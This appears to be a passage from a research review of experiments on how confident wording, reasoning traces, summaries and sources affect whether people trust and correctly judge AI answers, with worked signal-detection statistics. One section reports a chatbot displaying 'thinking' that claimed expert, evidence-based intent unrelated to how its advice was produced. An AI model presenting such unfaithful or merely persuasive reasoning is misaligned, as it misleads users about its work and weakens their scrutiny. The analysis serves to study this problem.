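Wording had a statistically significant effect on error reports, but not on agreement or trust. The hedged and confident versions differed most clearly. Taken alone, the 6.5-point gap between neutral and confident wording has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, before adjusting for the scenario or type of error. The researchers conclude that confident wording suppresses error detection and leaves trust intact.

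### Do readers see fewer errors or just report fewer?

That conclusion depends on what the percentages are averages of. The researchers describe them as averages across the three types of error, but the numbers don't fit this description. People reported an error in 58.2% of flawed chains on average, whereas the three wordings average 46.0%. Including the error-free chains brings the first figure down to 47.6%, which is much closer. The ratings match almost exactly:

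| Average | Error reported | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings | 46.0% | 3.78 | 2.65 |
| Flawed chains only | 58.2% | 3.63 | 2.47 |
| Flawed and error-free chains | 47.6% | 3.78 | 2.66 |

So the 40.5% for confident wording almost certainly includes chains with no errors, where reporting an error is a false alarm. A fall in that percentage could mean that people became worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones, or that they became less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

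Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). It compares the share of flawed items that people flag with the share of error-free items that they flag, after converting each share to a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of flawed chains flagged) − z(share of error-free chains flagged)

A d′ of zero means people can't tell error-free chains from flawed ones, and higher values mean they can do so more reliably. The next table shows two ways of arriving at the published averages. The split between error-free and flawed chains is invented.

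| Case | Error-free chains flagged | Flawed chains flagged | Average over all chains | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 15% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 1.2 |
| Confident wording, if readers see errors less well | 15% | 49.0% | 40.5% | 1.0 |
| Confident wording, if readers are only less willing to flag | 11% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 1.2 |

The last two rows differ by only four points in false alarms and about one point in errors caught. An experiment would need far more than 800 single judgements to distinguish them.

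The researchers plot the results separately by wording and type of error, and report that the drop with confident wording was largest for omissions. Their appendix also separates right verdicts from wrong ones. On wrong verdicts, confident wording lowered error reports relative to neutral wording, and hedging raised them slightly. The drop was therefore not confined to false alarms. It couldn't have been, because a fall of 6.5 points across all the chains would otherwise require a fall of about 26 points on the error-free ones, and people flagged only 15.5% of those to begin with. But both explanations predict fewer reports on flawed chains. Splitting 800 people by verdict, type of chain and wording also leaves only about 33 in each group, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

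The statistical model doesn't settle the question either. Its coefficient for confident wording is −0.49, which means the odds of reporting an error fell by about 39%. However, the model lets the effect of wording differ between types of chain, with the neutrally worded, error-free chain as the reference case. In such a model, that coefficient normally describes the effect of confident wording on error-free chains alone. If that is true here, the most prominent statistic in the analysis shows a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement.

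In the same experiment, people's willingness to report errors changed for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. When the verdict was right, 4% of people reported an error in an error-free chain, and an average of 46% reported one in the flawed chains. When the verdict was wrong, both rates were about 23 points higher, at 27% and 69%. People who disliked the conclusion seem to have been more willing to call the reasoning faulty, whether or not it was. Confident wording might similarly make people less willing to report errors, though to a lesser extent.

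The same trade-off applies to AI models that check reasoning. When the researchers asked an AI judge only whether a chain contained an error, it flagged 31% of omissions and 20% of error-free chains. Giving it definitions of the three types of error made it a better checker, because it then flagged 79% of omissions and still only 20% of error-free chains. When it was also told to look for missing premises, it flagged 90% of omissions but 50% of error-free chains, so much of that change came from flagging more chains whether or not they contained errors.

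The experiment is reasonably good evidence that people are less likely to report a problem in confident-sounding reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they are less able to find one. Either effect could mislead users, because fewer readers would object to wrong reasoning that sounds sure. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If confident wording only makes people less willing to object, adding hedges everywhere would produce more objections to right and wrong reasoning alike, much as randomly placed hedges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on answers without reasoning.

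Records of real conversations don't clearly show the drop in scrutiny. In the chats that Biswas and Lin analysed, boosters (words that express certainty) were not associated with less checking or challenging. This evidence is only loosely comparable, because a challenge in a chat may concern the answer rather than the reasoning. The study used a language model to label replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. No second reviewer checked the labels, so the study doesn't show how consistently people would apply them.

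### Trust and agreement with the verdict

In the moral-judgement experiment, people's trust in a response correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Reporting an error correlated with lower trust (−0.45) and, less strongly, with lower agreement (−0.29).

Among people who saw a flawed chain, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 that people gave error-free chains. Missing the error may have kept trust high, or people who already liked the verdict may not have looked hard for faults. The ratings can't show which, because nobody assigned participants to notice or miss an error. The researchers say their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

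An error-free chain leading to a wrong verdict received an average trust rating of 1.97, while flawed chains leading to a right verdict received between 3.02 and 3.72, depending on the type of error. People probably agreed with the right verdicts and rejected the wrong one, so they gave much more trust to flawed reasoning when they probably shared its conclusion.

The researchers counted a verdict as "right" if it matched the label in a public dataset of moral scenarios, and they note that those labels record the consensus of the people who made them. A participant who disagreed with a "right" verdict was not necessarily mistaken. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people respond to conclusions they dislike, but only a rough guide to how they respond to false ones.

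### Why did wording affect trust in only one experiment?

The moral-judgement experiment probably had enough participants to detect an effect as large as the one Sun and colleagues found. Their difference of 0.39 on a five-point scale is equivalent to nearly 0.6 on the seven-point scale used in the moral-judgement experiment. There, trust was only 0.14 points higher with confident wording than with hedged wording, and the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. At least three differences in design could explain why the experiment didn't find the larger effect.

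The first difference is how directly each experiment expressed certainty. Sun and colleagues ended the rationale with a complete first-person sentence that was only about certainty. In the moral-judgement experiment, hedges and boosters were scattered through a longer argument. The researchers counted these words to confirm that the versions differed, but a count doesn't show that readers noticed the difference. The neutral versions may also have contained some hedges, because GPT-4V had instructions to state any uncertainty explicitly.

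Participants in the factual experiment could also compare rationales, because they saw confident, doubtful and plain endings across six questions. This would have made the wording stand out and may have let some of them guess what the researchers were testing. Participants in the moral-judgement experiment each saw only one chain, so they couldn't tell whether a word like "clearly" was usual for that system. Regular chatbot users can make such comparisons, so the factual experiment is closer to their situation in that respect, but real systems don't vary their certainty in such a neat pattern.

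Finally, people rely on how sure a source sounds mainly when they can't judge the answer themselves. Most people already have a view on a moral question, so they can compare the model's verdict with that view and learn little from how certain the model sounds. In the moral-judgement experiment, trust was closely tied to agreement, which fits this explanation, although people don't depend much on the source for a question as easy as the one about Miami either.

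The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, and only one of them used images, so their results can't show which difference matters most. Adding the explicit sentence from the factual experiment to the end of the reasoning chains in the moral experiment would test the first explanation. Showing each participant in the factual experiment only one question would test the second.

### How large is the effect of wording compared with correctness?

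The next table shows the results of both experiments. Wording effects compare the most confident version with the most doubtful one. For the moral-judgement experiment, the figures for flawed reasoning are averages over the three types of error.

| Outcome | Confident minus doubtful wording | Sound minus flawed reasoning | Right minus wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: trust in the information (1 to 5) | +0.39 | +0.28 | not varied |
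| Factual: answer accepted | +12 points | +8 points | not varied |
| Factual: confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | +0.65 | +0.30 | not varied |
| Moral: trust (1 to 7) | +0.14 | +0.76 | +1.84 |
| Moral: agreement (1 to 7) | +0.08 | +0.58 | +2.61 |
| Moral: error reported | −10 points | −43 points | −24 points |

In the factual experiment, the wording of one sentence at the end mattered at least as much as whether the reasoning above it was sound. Sun and colleagues describe the effects of correctness as smaller, which is consistent with the averages. But the two effects on trust in the information differed by only 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance with 408 judgements. The gap was wider for people's confidence in their own decisions, where wording had about twice the effect of correctness.

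The order is reversed in the moral-judgement experiment, where flawed reasoning reduced trust about five times as much as hedged wording did, and a wrong verdict about thirteen times as much. Wording had a significant effect only on error reports, and even there planting an error had roughly four times the effect of changing the wording.

Neither ranking holds for readers in general, because each depends on how strong the researchers made their changes. Confident wording would probably seem to have a small effect compared with making a rationale too muddled to follow, and a large one compared with getting a date slightly wrong. The flawed Miami rationale contradicts itself within two sentences, yet 86% of answers with flawed rationales were accepted, probably because many people already knew the answer or could see that it was right, and so had less reason to penalise the steps.

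The table also has a gap where the most useful evidence would be. The factual experiment varied the wording and the reasoning but apparently not the answer. The moral-judgement experiment varied all three, but its wrong answers were departures from a moral consensus, and its results for wording within right and wrong verdicts rest on small groups. Neither one measured how often people accept a factually wrong answer when the reasoning behind it sounds certain. (Whether seeing reasoning of any kind helps people tell right answers from wrong ones is a separate question.)

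### How often does models' reasoning contain hedges and boosters?

The effect of strong wording on readers matters more if models use it often, so the moral-judgement paper examines hedges and boosters in reasoning about moral scenarios from six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Boosters appeared in roughly 35% to 50% of the responses and hedges in 24% to 48%. The researchers call this a systematic bias towards confident reasoning, but the two ranges overlap heavily, and they note that the gap varied between models.

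These figures are also a poor guide to what users ordinarily see. Two of the three prompts behind them told the model to state or mark its certainty, which would likely produce more of both kinds of wording. Without such an instruction, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely used either kind. A longer text also has more chances to include at least one "definitely" or "might", so the share of responses containing a booster is a weak measure of how sure a response sounds overall.

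The same analysis found that omissions, which readers find hardest to notice, were the most common error in the models' own reasoning. This finding relies on GPT-5.2 to judge what counts as an omission, although two human reviewers agreed on 92% of the labels in a sample. When the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 more strictly to stick to what it could see and state any uncertainty, the share of its chains judged to contain an error fell only from 23% to 19%. With 50 scenarios for each prompt, a difference that small could easily be chance.

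### "Thinking" that promises expertise or care

Displayed reasoning can also affect trust by describing the system's intentions. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a situation that had upset them. For two of the three groups, a panel showed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its advice appeared. One of these groups read that the chatbot aimed to offer expert, evidence-based guidance, and the other that it aimed to be empathetic and supportive. The third group saw no thinking.

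GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same prompt in all three conditions. The stated intentions therefore did not describe how the model arrived at its advice, and the promise of expert guidance did not make the advice more expert.

| Measure | Expertise | Emotional support | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 71.6 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
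| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 4.71 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.29 | 5.19 |

People who saw the expertise text gave significantly higher ratings for understanding and trust than people who saw no thinking. The emotional text raised ratings of warmth and emotional responsiveness. Differences in perceived competence and in people's wish to use the chatbot again could be due to chance.

Only one of the four statements used to measure trust is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The thinking text often restated the person's problem, for example by mentioning guilt about time spent with parents, and this alone could have made people feel better understood. The pause may also have contributed, since several participants took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their situation carefully, although at least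 one found it irritating. The two kinds of thinking text did not differ significantly on this measure, so the experiment doesn't show that the promise of expertise caused the result.

It also did not record whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it. Some people who saw the emotional text said it made them more willing to listen. Others found it patronising or fake. After reading it, one person expected more empathetic and personal advice and was disappointed by the plain suggestion that followed.

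Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the ordinary chatbot answers they analysed referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% included a web address the user could open. These appeals to expertise differ from boosters because they give a reason for confidence. But if the answer doesn't identify the research or the expert, the reader can't check that reason any more easily than a bare "clearly".

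## Does seeing the reasoning help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Seeing a model's reasoning might help readers spot mistakes they would miss from the answer alone, as seeing a person's working can. Or it might just make every answer look better supported. Either effect would lead people to accept more right answers, so an experiment can't tell the two apart unless it also measures how many wrong answers people accept.

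### Accepting more answers or telling them apart

The measure d′, used above for error reports, can also separate these two effects. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each answer seems convincing to the reader to some degree, and that the reader accepts any answer that seems convincing enough. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. d′ is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it with the same formula as before, using the shares of right and wrong answers that readers accept.

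A second measure, the *criterion*, describes how convincing an answer has to be before the reader accepts it:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A criterion of zero means the reader leans towards neither accepting nor rejecting answers, and a negative criterion means the reader leans towards accepting them. The next table gives invented figures for a batch of answers, half of which are right.

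| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 | 55% |
| Makes readers more willing to accept | 75% | 66% | 0.26 | −0.54 | 54.5% |
| Makes readers better at telling answers apart | 68% | 42% | 0.67 | −0.13 | 63% |

People who see the display with 75% acceptance of right answers accept more answers, both right and wrong, than people who see the answer alone, and they judge no more accurately. Someone who compared the displays only on right answers would choose this one and miss the rise in wrong answers accepted.

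The formulas assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. Researchers who pool judgements from many people also assume that everyone has a similar criterion. Estimates of d′ from pooled data are therefore rough, but still more informative than acceptance rates for right answers alone.

### Traces, summaries and arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow the reasoning but not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

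The study had five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or one argument for the answer and one against. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, with d′ and the criterion calculated from those rates. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

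| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

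For people who saw only the answer, d′ is 0.264 − 0.105, or about 0.16, so they did little better than guessing. Compared with them, people who also saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.674 − 0.100, or 0.57. People who saw arguments for and against accepted about 7 points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones, which gives 0.459 + 0.078, or 0.54. The trace and the arguments left people about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people with a trace were more inclined to accept answers.

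### Do traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues, by contrast, describe reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and say that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Part of their case is that people who saw a trace accepted more answers overall, including more wrong ones, than people who saw two-sided arguments. They suggest that people see familiar problem-solving language and infer that the answer must be right. They also cite research showing that a trace can be wrong when its answer is right, and vice versa, so a plausible trace is weak evidence for its answer.

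But traces did more than make people readier to accept any answer. If that had been their only effect, d′ would have stayed at 0.16, and people willing to accept 75% of right answers would also have accepted about 70% of wrong ones. They actually accepted 54%. According to the paper, two-sided arguments were the only display to bring false trust below its level with the answer alone, but its own figures show that all four displays did so. People judged about 60% of answers correctly with both traces and two-sided arguments.

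The best evidence for the persuasion account is how participants responded when asked whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts for participants who saw a trace.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.20 |
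| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.82 |

Participants who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer, including 43 of 51 wrong ones. Those who found it unhelpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A trace may therefore be most useful when readers notice a problem in it and reject the answer. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

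The experiment is also too small to settle the argument. Each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The gain from adding a trace is 0.42, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.93, and the gain from two-sided arguments is 0.38, with a similar margin. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every judgement as independent, although each person made eight judgements and half of all judgements concerned the same four problems. An unusually persuasive trace for one of the two wrong answers that everyone saw could have changed the results noticeably.

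The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for two-sided arguments over the answer alone. In its regression, people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly, with an interval from 3% to 47%. The raw counts are less conclusive. People judged correctly 116 times out of 192 with two-sided arguments and 102 times out of 192 with the answer alone, so the odds were 26% lower with the answer alone, with an interval from 51% lower to 11% higher. Allowing for differences between people and problems would normally widen the interval, so the published one looks too narrow. In the same regression, correct judgements were almost equally likely with traces and with two-sided arguments.

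The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning of any kind helped, and they give no good reason to think two-sided arguments helped more than traces. But they suggest that traces and one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept an answer.

### Who benefits from the extra text?

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they couldn't, 46.7% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, compared with 58.9% with a trace, 57.0% with a summary and 56.7% with two-sided arguments. Among those who said they already knew the answer, 80.0% were correct with the answer alone, compared with 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, since people who can solve the problem don't need help and may abandon a correct judgement after reading a long argument.

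People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But DeepSeek V3 had written that argument afterwards and had played no part in solving the problem, so how well a text seemed to explain the model's behaviour was a poor guide to where it came from.

Two-sided arguments have a similar weakness, because the model had to produce objections even when there was nothing to object to. In one published example, the case against a correctly solved integral lists mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without pointing to any in the solution. A careful reader could take this weak case as a sign that the answer is right, while someone skimming might just see a list of problems.

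Which display is more useful depends on how often the model is right. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, people judge equally many answers correctly with traces and with two-sided arguments when about half the answers are right. If 90% were right, they would judge 72% correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

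Someone who accepted every answer from that model would be right 90% of the time, more often than either group. These figures are only illustrative, because people would presumably accept more answers from a model they knew to be reliable. Still, a display that helps people judge an unreliable model could lead them to reject too many answers from a reliable one.

### Explanations of facts that readers can't work out

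Readers may notice an error in a calculation they can follow, but they can't check a stated fact, such as the percentage of human skin that is water, if they don't already know it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also run the medical experiment on hedges, tested explanations that state such facts in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong.

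Theta's answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links to real sources. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Any explanation that came with a wrong answer was therefore written to support that answer, as in Palod and colleagues' one-sided condition.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
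|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot test answered correctly, and on such questions the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible. The differences between displays are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

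Explanations made people agree more with right answers and somewhat more with wrong ones. They appeared to raise d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by 0.17, but the margin of error was about 0.3, so it isn't clear that they helped. Sources raised d′ by 0.49, which is unlikely to be chance. That gain depended on the sources being good, and the researchers found that theirs were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

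People rated the quality of the justification almost the same whether the explanation supported a right answer (5.52 out of 7) or a wrong one (5.51). When answers had no sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of cases in which people said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones. Users who stop asking questions after reading a plausible explanation lose one of the easiest ways to discover a mistake.

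These results don't contradict those of Palod and colleagues, whose estimate for one-sided arguments is too imprecise to rule out no improvement. They also fit the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at identifying right answers. If explanations help more with calculations than with facts, the most likely reason is that readers can check a calculation. An experiment could test this by giving the same people both kinds of question, but neither of these studies did.

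### Explanations that contradict themselves

Readers can also spot an error without knowing the subject when an explanation contradicts its own answer. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million.

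People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. Contradictions seem to have made some people more skeptical, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. The explanations were short, non-technical paragraphs. In a trace of several thousand words, the conflicting statements might be pages apart and harder to notice.

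Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had written rather than assigning them at random, so the three questions may also have differed from the other nine in ways that made people more sceptical. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject right answers because of one. The flawed rationales in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggest that some would, though most people accepted those answers too.

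Even when they had links, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because those who did were already suspicious or more careful.

### More trust but no better scores

The experiments so far asked people to judge or adopt a single answer. Fernandes and colleagues let people question the AI as they worked, which is closer to ordinary use. In their preregistered experiment, 559 people in the United States each answered ten logical-reasoning questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They had to consult the AI at least once on every question and could ask as many follow-ups as they liked.

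One group saw only the AI's answers, another read a full trace before revealing each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI got five out of ten right, so a person who copied its answers would score about 5. They had predicted that either the full trace or the summary would raise people's scores.

| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
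|---|---|---|---|
| Score (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participant's estimate of own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| AUROC of confidence in own answers | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Brier score of that confidence | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Both kinds of trace significantly raised trust without raising scores. People who saw summaries did about as well as people who saw only the answer, and the groups were big enough to mostly rule out a benefit from summaries of more than about a quarter of a question. People who saw full traces did significantly worse than both other groups.

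Participants' confidence also barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC below 0.6), and the differences between groups could be due to chance. All three groups had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for reporting 50% confidence every time.

People overestimated their scores by 2.44 questions with full traces and by 1.74 with answers only. The gap was larger with full traces because people scored lower, while their estimates were almost identical to those of the other groups.

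The result for full traces is hard to interpret because that group also used a different model. Its traces and answers came from the small model gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but they may have differed in which mistakes they made, how clearly they wrote, or how they handled follow-up questions.

The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves. It may have, but people could also have settled on a wrong option halfway through a long trace and never changed their minds. The comparison between summaries and answers alone doesn't have these problems, since both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button.

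Participants' descriptions of how they used the AI suggest why the text didn't help much. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, and 20.8% said they first worked out an answer and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, 27.5% described the first approach and 28.6% the second. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one person asked the AI to "dumb it down".

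Fernandes and colleagues think that people mistook a pleasant, fluent interaction for good performance. Both trace groups rated the system as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate their scores more. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the questions, so some may have enjoyed the experience more because they thought they had done well.

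The study also doesn't separately report how often people adopted the AI's right and wrong answers, so there is no d′ to compare with the other studies. Summaries might have led people to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, which would leave the average score unchanged. The study does show that higher trust isn't evidence of better judgment.

### Preferred formats and planted errors

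If people could recognise which reasoning formats help them find mistakes, products could simply offer the formats users prefer. Lim and colleagues tested whether they can, with 50 people recruited through classes at the researchers' university. GPT-5 answered the same problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the traces and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one.

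| Format | Preferred overall | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Sequence of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
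| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

People located only 57.1% of the planted errors in the most popular format, which set out a plan and then followed it. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% and flagged the fewest sound traces as faulty. When asked which format made them most confident in a decision, 16 people chose the one with a plan and four chose plain steps.

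When the reasoning was presented as a sequence of smaller problems, people located 90.5% of the errors but also flagged 20.8% of the sound traces, the highest rate of any format. Most people also picked this format as the best for locating errors. Some may have preferred it because they had found so many apparent errors, including ones that weren't there.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence, though. Each person judged each format once in this task, and about half of those traces were sound, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% probably comes from three judgements. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and a plan is much too large to come from so few.

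The design may have made errors easier to find than in a real product. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors in some and not in others, so someone who had just read a sound version could notice a changed number without following the argument. The order was random, so this shouldn't have systematically favoured one format, but it probably raised the success rates. For one of the three types of problem, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the sequence of smaller problems and the general template, so the results for those two reflect a different mix of tasks from the other four.

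The experiment measured scrutiny of the reasoning and did not test whether people would accept an answer the model got wrong on its own. A person who is good at finding a single altered step may still miss a misunderstanding that runs through the whole trace, because no step would look out of place.

### Does it help to understand the trace better?

*ReTrace* tested two interactive diagrams meant to make long reasoning traces easier to follow. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the steps of a DeepSeek R1 trace into phases, such as the first solution and later checks, and summarised each phase. One diagram showed the phases as nested boxes and the other along a timeline. Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as raw text and one in each diagram.

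The diagrams did improve people's understanding of the trace. Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with both diagrams, and they found the timeline significantly easier to use than raw text. Their estimates of how much of a raw trace consisted of checking were typically off by about 15 percentage points. With the diagrams, the error almost disappeared, but this is weak evidence of better understanding because the diagrams displayed the percentage.

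The questions were so easy that better understanding could hardly improve people's judgements of the answers. A fair test would need answers that people often misjudge without help, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment. The diagrams are a promising way to help people read traces, but they have not yet been tested this way, so it is unclear whether they also help people catch wrong answers.

The diagrams also showed how much of a trace can be checking. Verification and refinement together made up 65% of the steps in one of the three traces and 88% in another. Some participants were surprised by how often the model went back over its work, and this made some of them doubt the answer.

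That doubt isn't always justified. In one trace the paper reproduces, DeepSeek R1 solves a simple problem, correctly working out that a girl needs another $5 to buy a wallet. It then recalculates the total, rereads the question and sets up an equation, and gets $5 each time. A reader who took the rechecking as a sign that something was wrong would have doubted a correct answer.

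## Does a reasoning model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A reader can ask a reasoning model how sure it is and get a number or a level in reply, rather than guess what its rechecking means. Reasoning models' stated confidence generally matches their accuracy better than ordinary language models' does, but they are still overconfident on questions they often get wrong.

### How researchers ask for confidence

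*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompts for getting a model to state its confidence. The simplest asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The second told the model to analyse the question step by step, the third asked for a confidence at every step, and the fourth asked for five guesses with a probability for each.

These prompts go back to 2023, when Xiong and colleagues published *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and Tian and colleagues published *Just Ask for Calibration*. Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses because a model that lists alternatives may estimate more accurately how likely its top answer is to be right. According to Hiremath and Hiremath's *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that models overstated their confidence, especially on harder questions. In Mei and colleagues'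 tests of newer reasoning models, the choice of prompt made little difference on average, probably because these models work step by step anyway.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to work out an answer, reason about how sure they were, and then pick one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the six reasoning models rarely reasoned about how sure they were, so the researchers inserted an opening phrase that made them start. The resulting levels may therefore differ from what a user would get by simply asking.

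*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns whether a particular answer is right. The results below are for confidence stated after reasoning, except for a few comparisons with models that did no reasoning.

### Where the number comes from

A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so the number need not equal the probability the model assigned to its answer. Hiremath and Hiremath note that it may instead reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt, or how fluent the preceding reasoning was.

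The confidence number a model states isn't arbitrary, however. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced it through the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, mainly using trivia questions. They tested whether the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or has already stored something by the time it finishes the answer.

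The researchers gave the model a text containing a question, its answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence level. A model of this kind processes text in order, so its hidden states at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. When the researchers shifted those hidden states along the direction that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same change one token later had no effect.

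Copying the hidden states at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the second question and its answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the drop was not just the result of disturbing the network. The hidden states therefore already contained some assessment of the answer before the model was asked for its confidence.

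That stored assessment also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone did. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect more than those probabilities, but this doesn't make it more accurate. In these tests, Gemma's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. For the main experiments, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and used answers of only a few tokens. They report similar evidence from one reasoning model, Magistral Small, but a model that states its confidence after thousands of tokens of reasoning has far more text to draw on.

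### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

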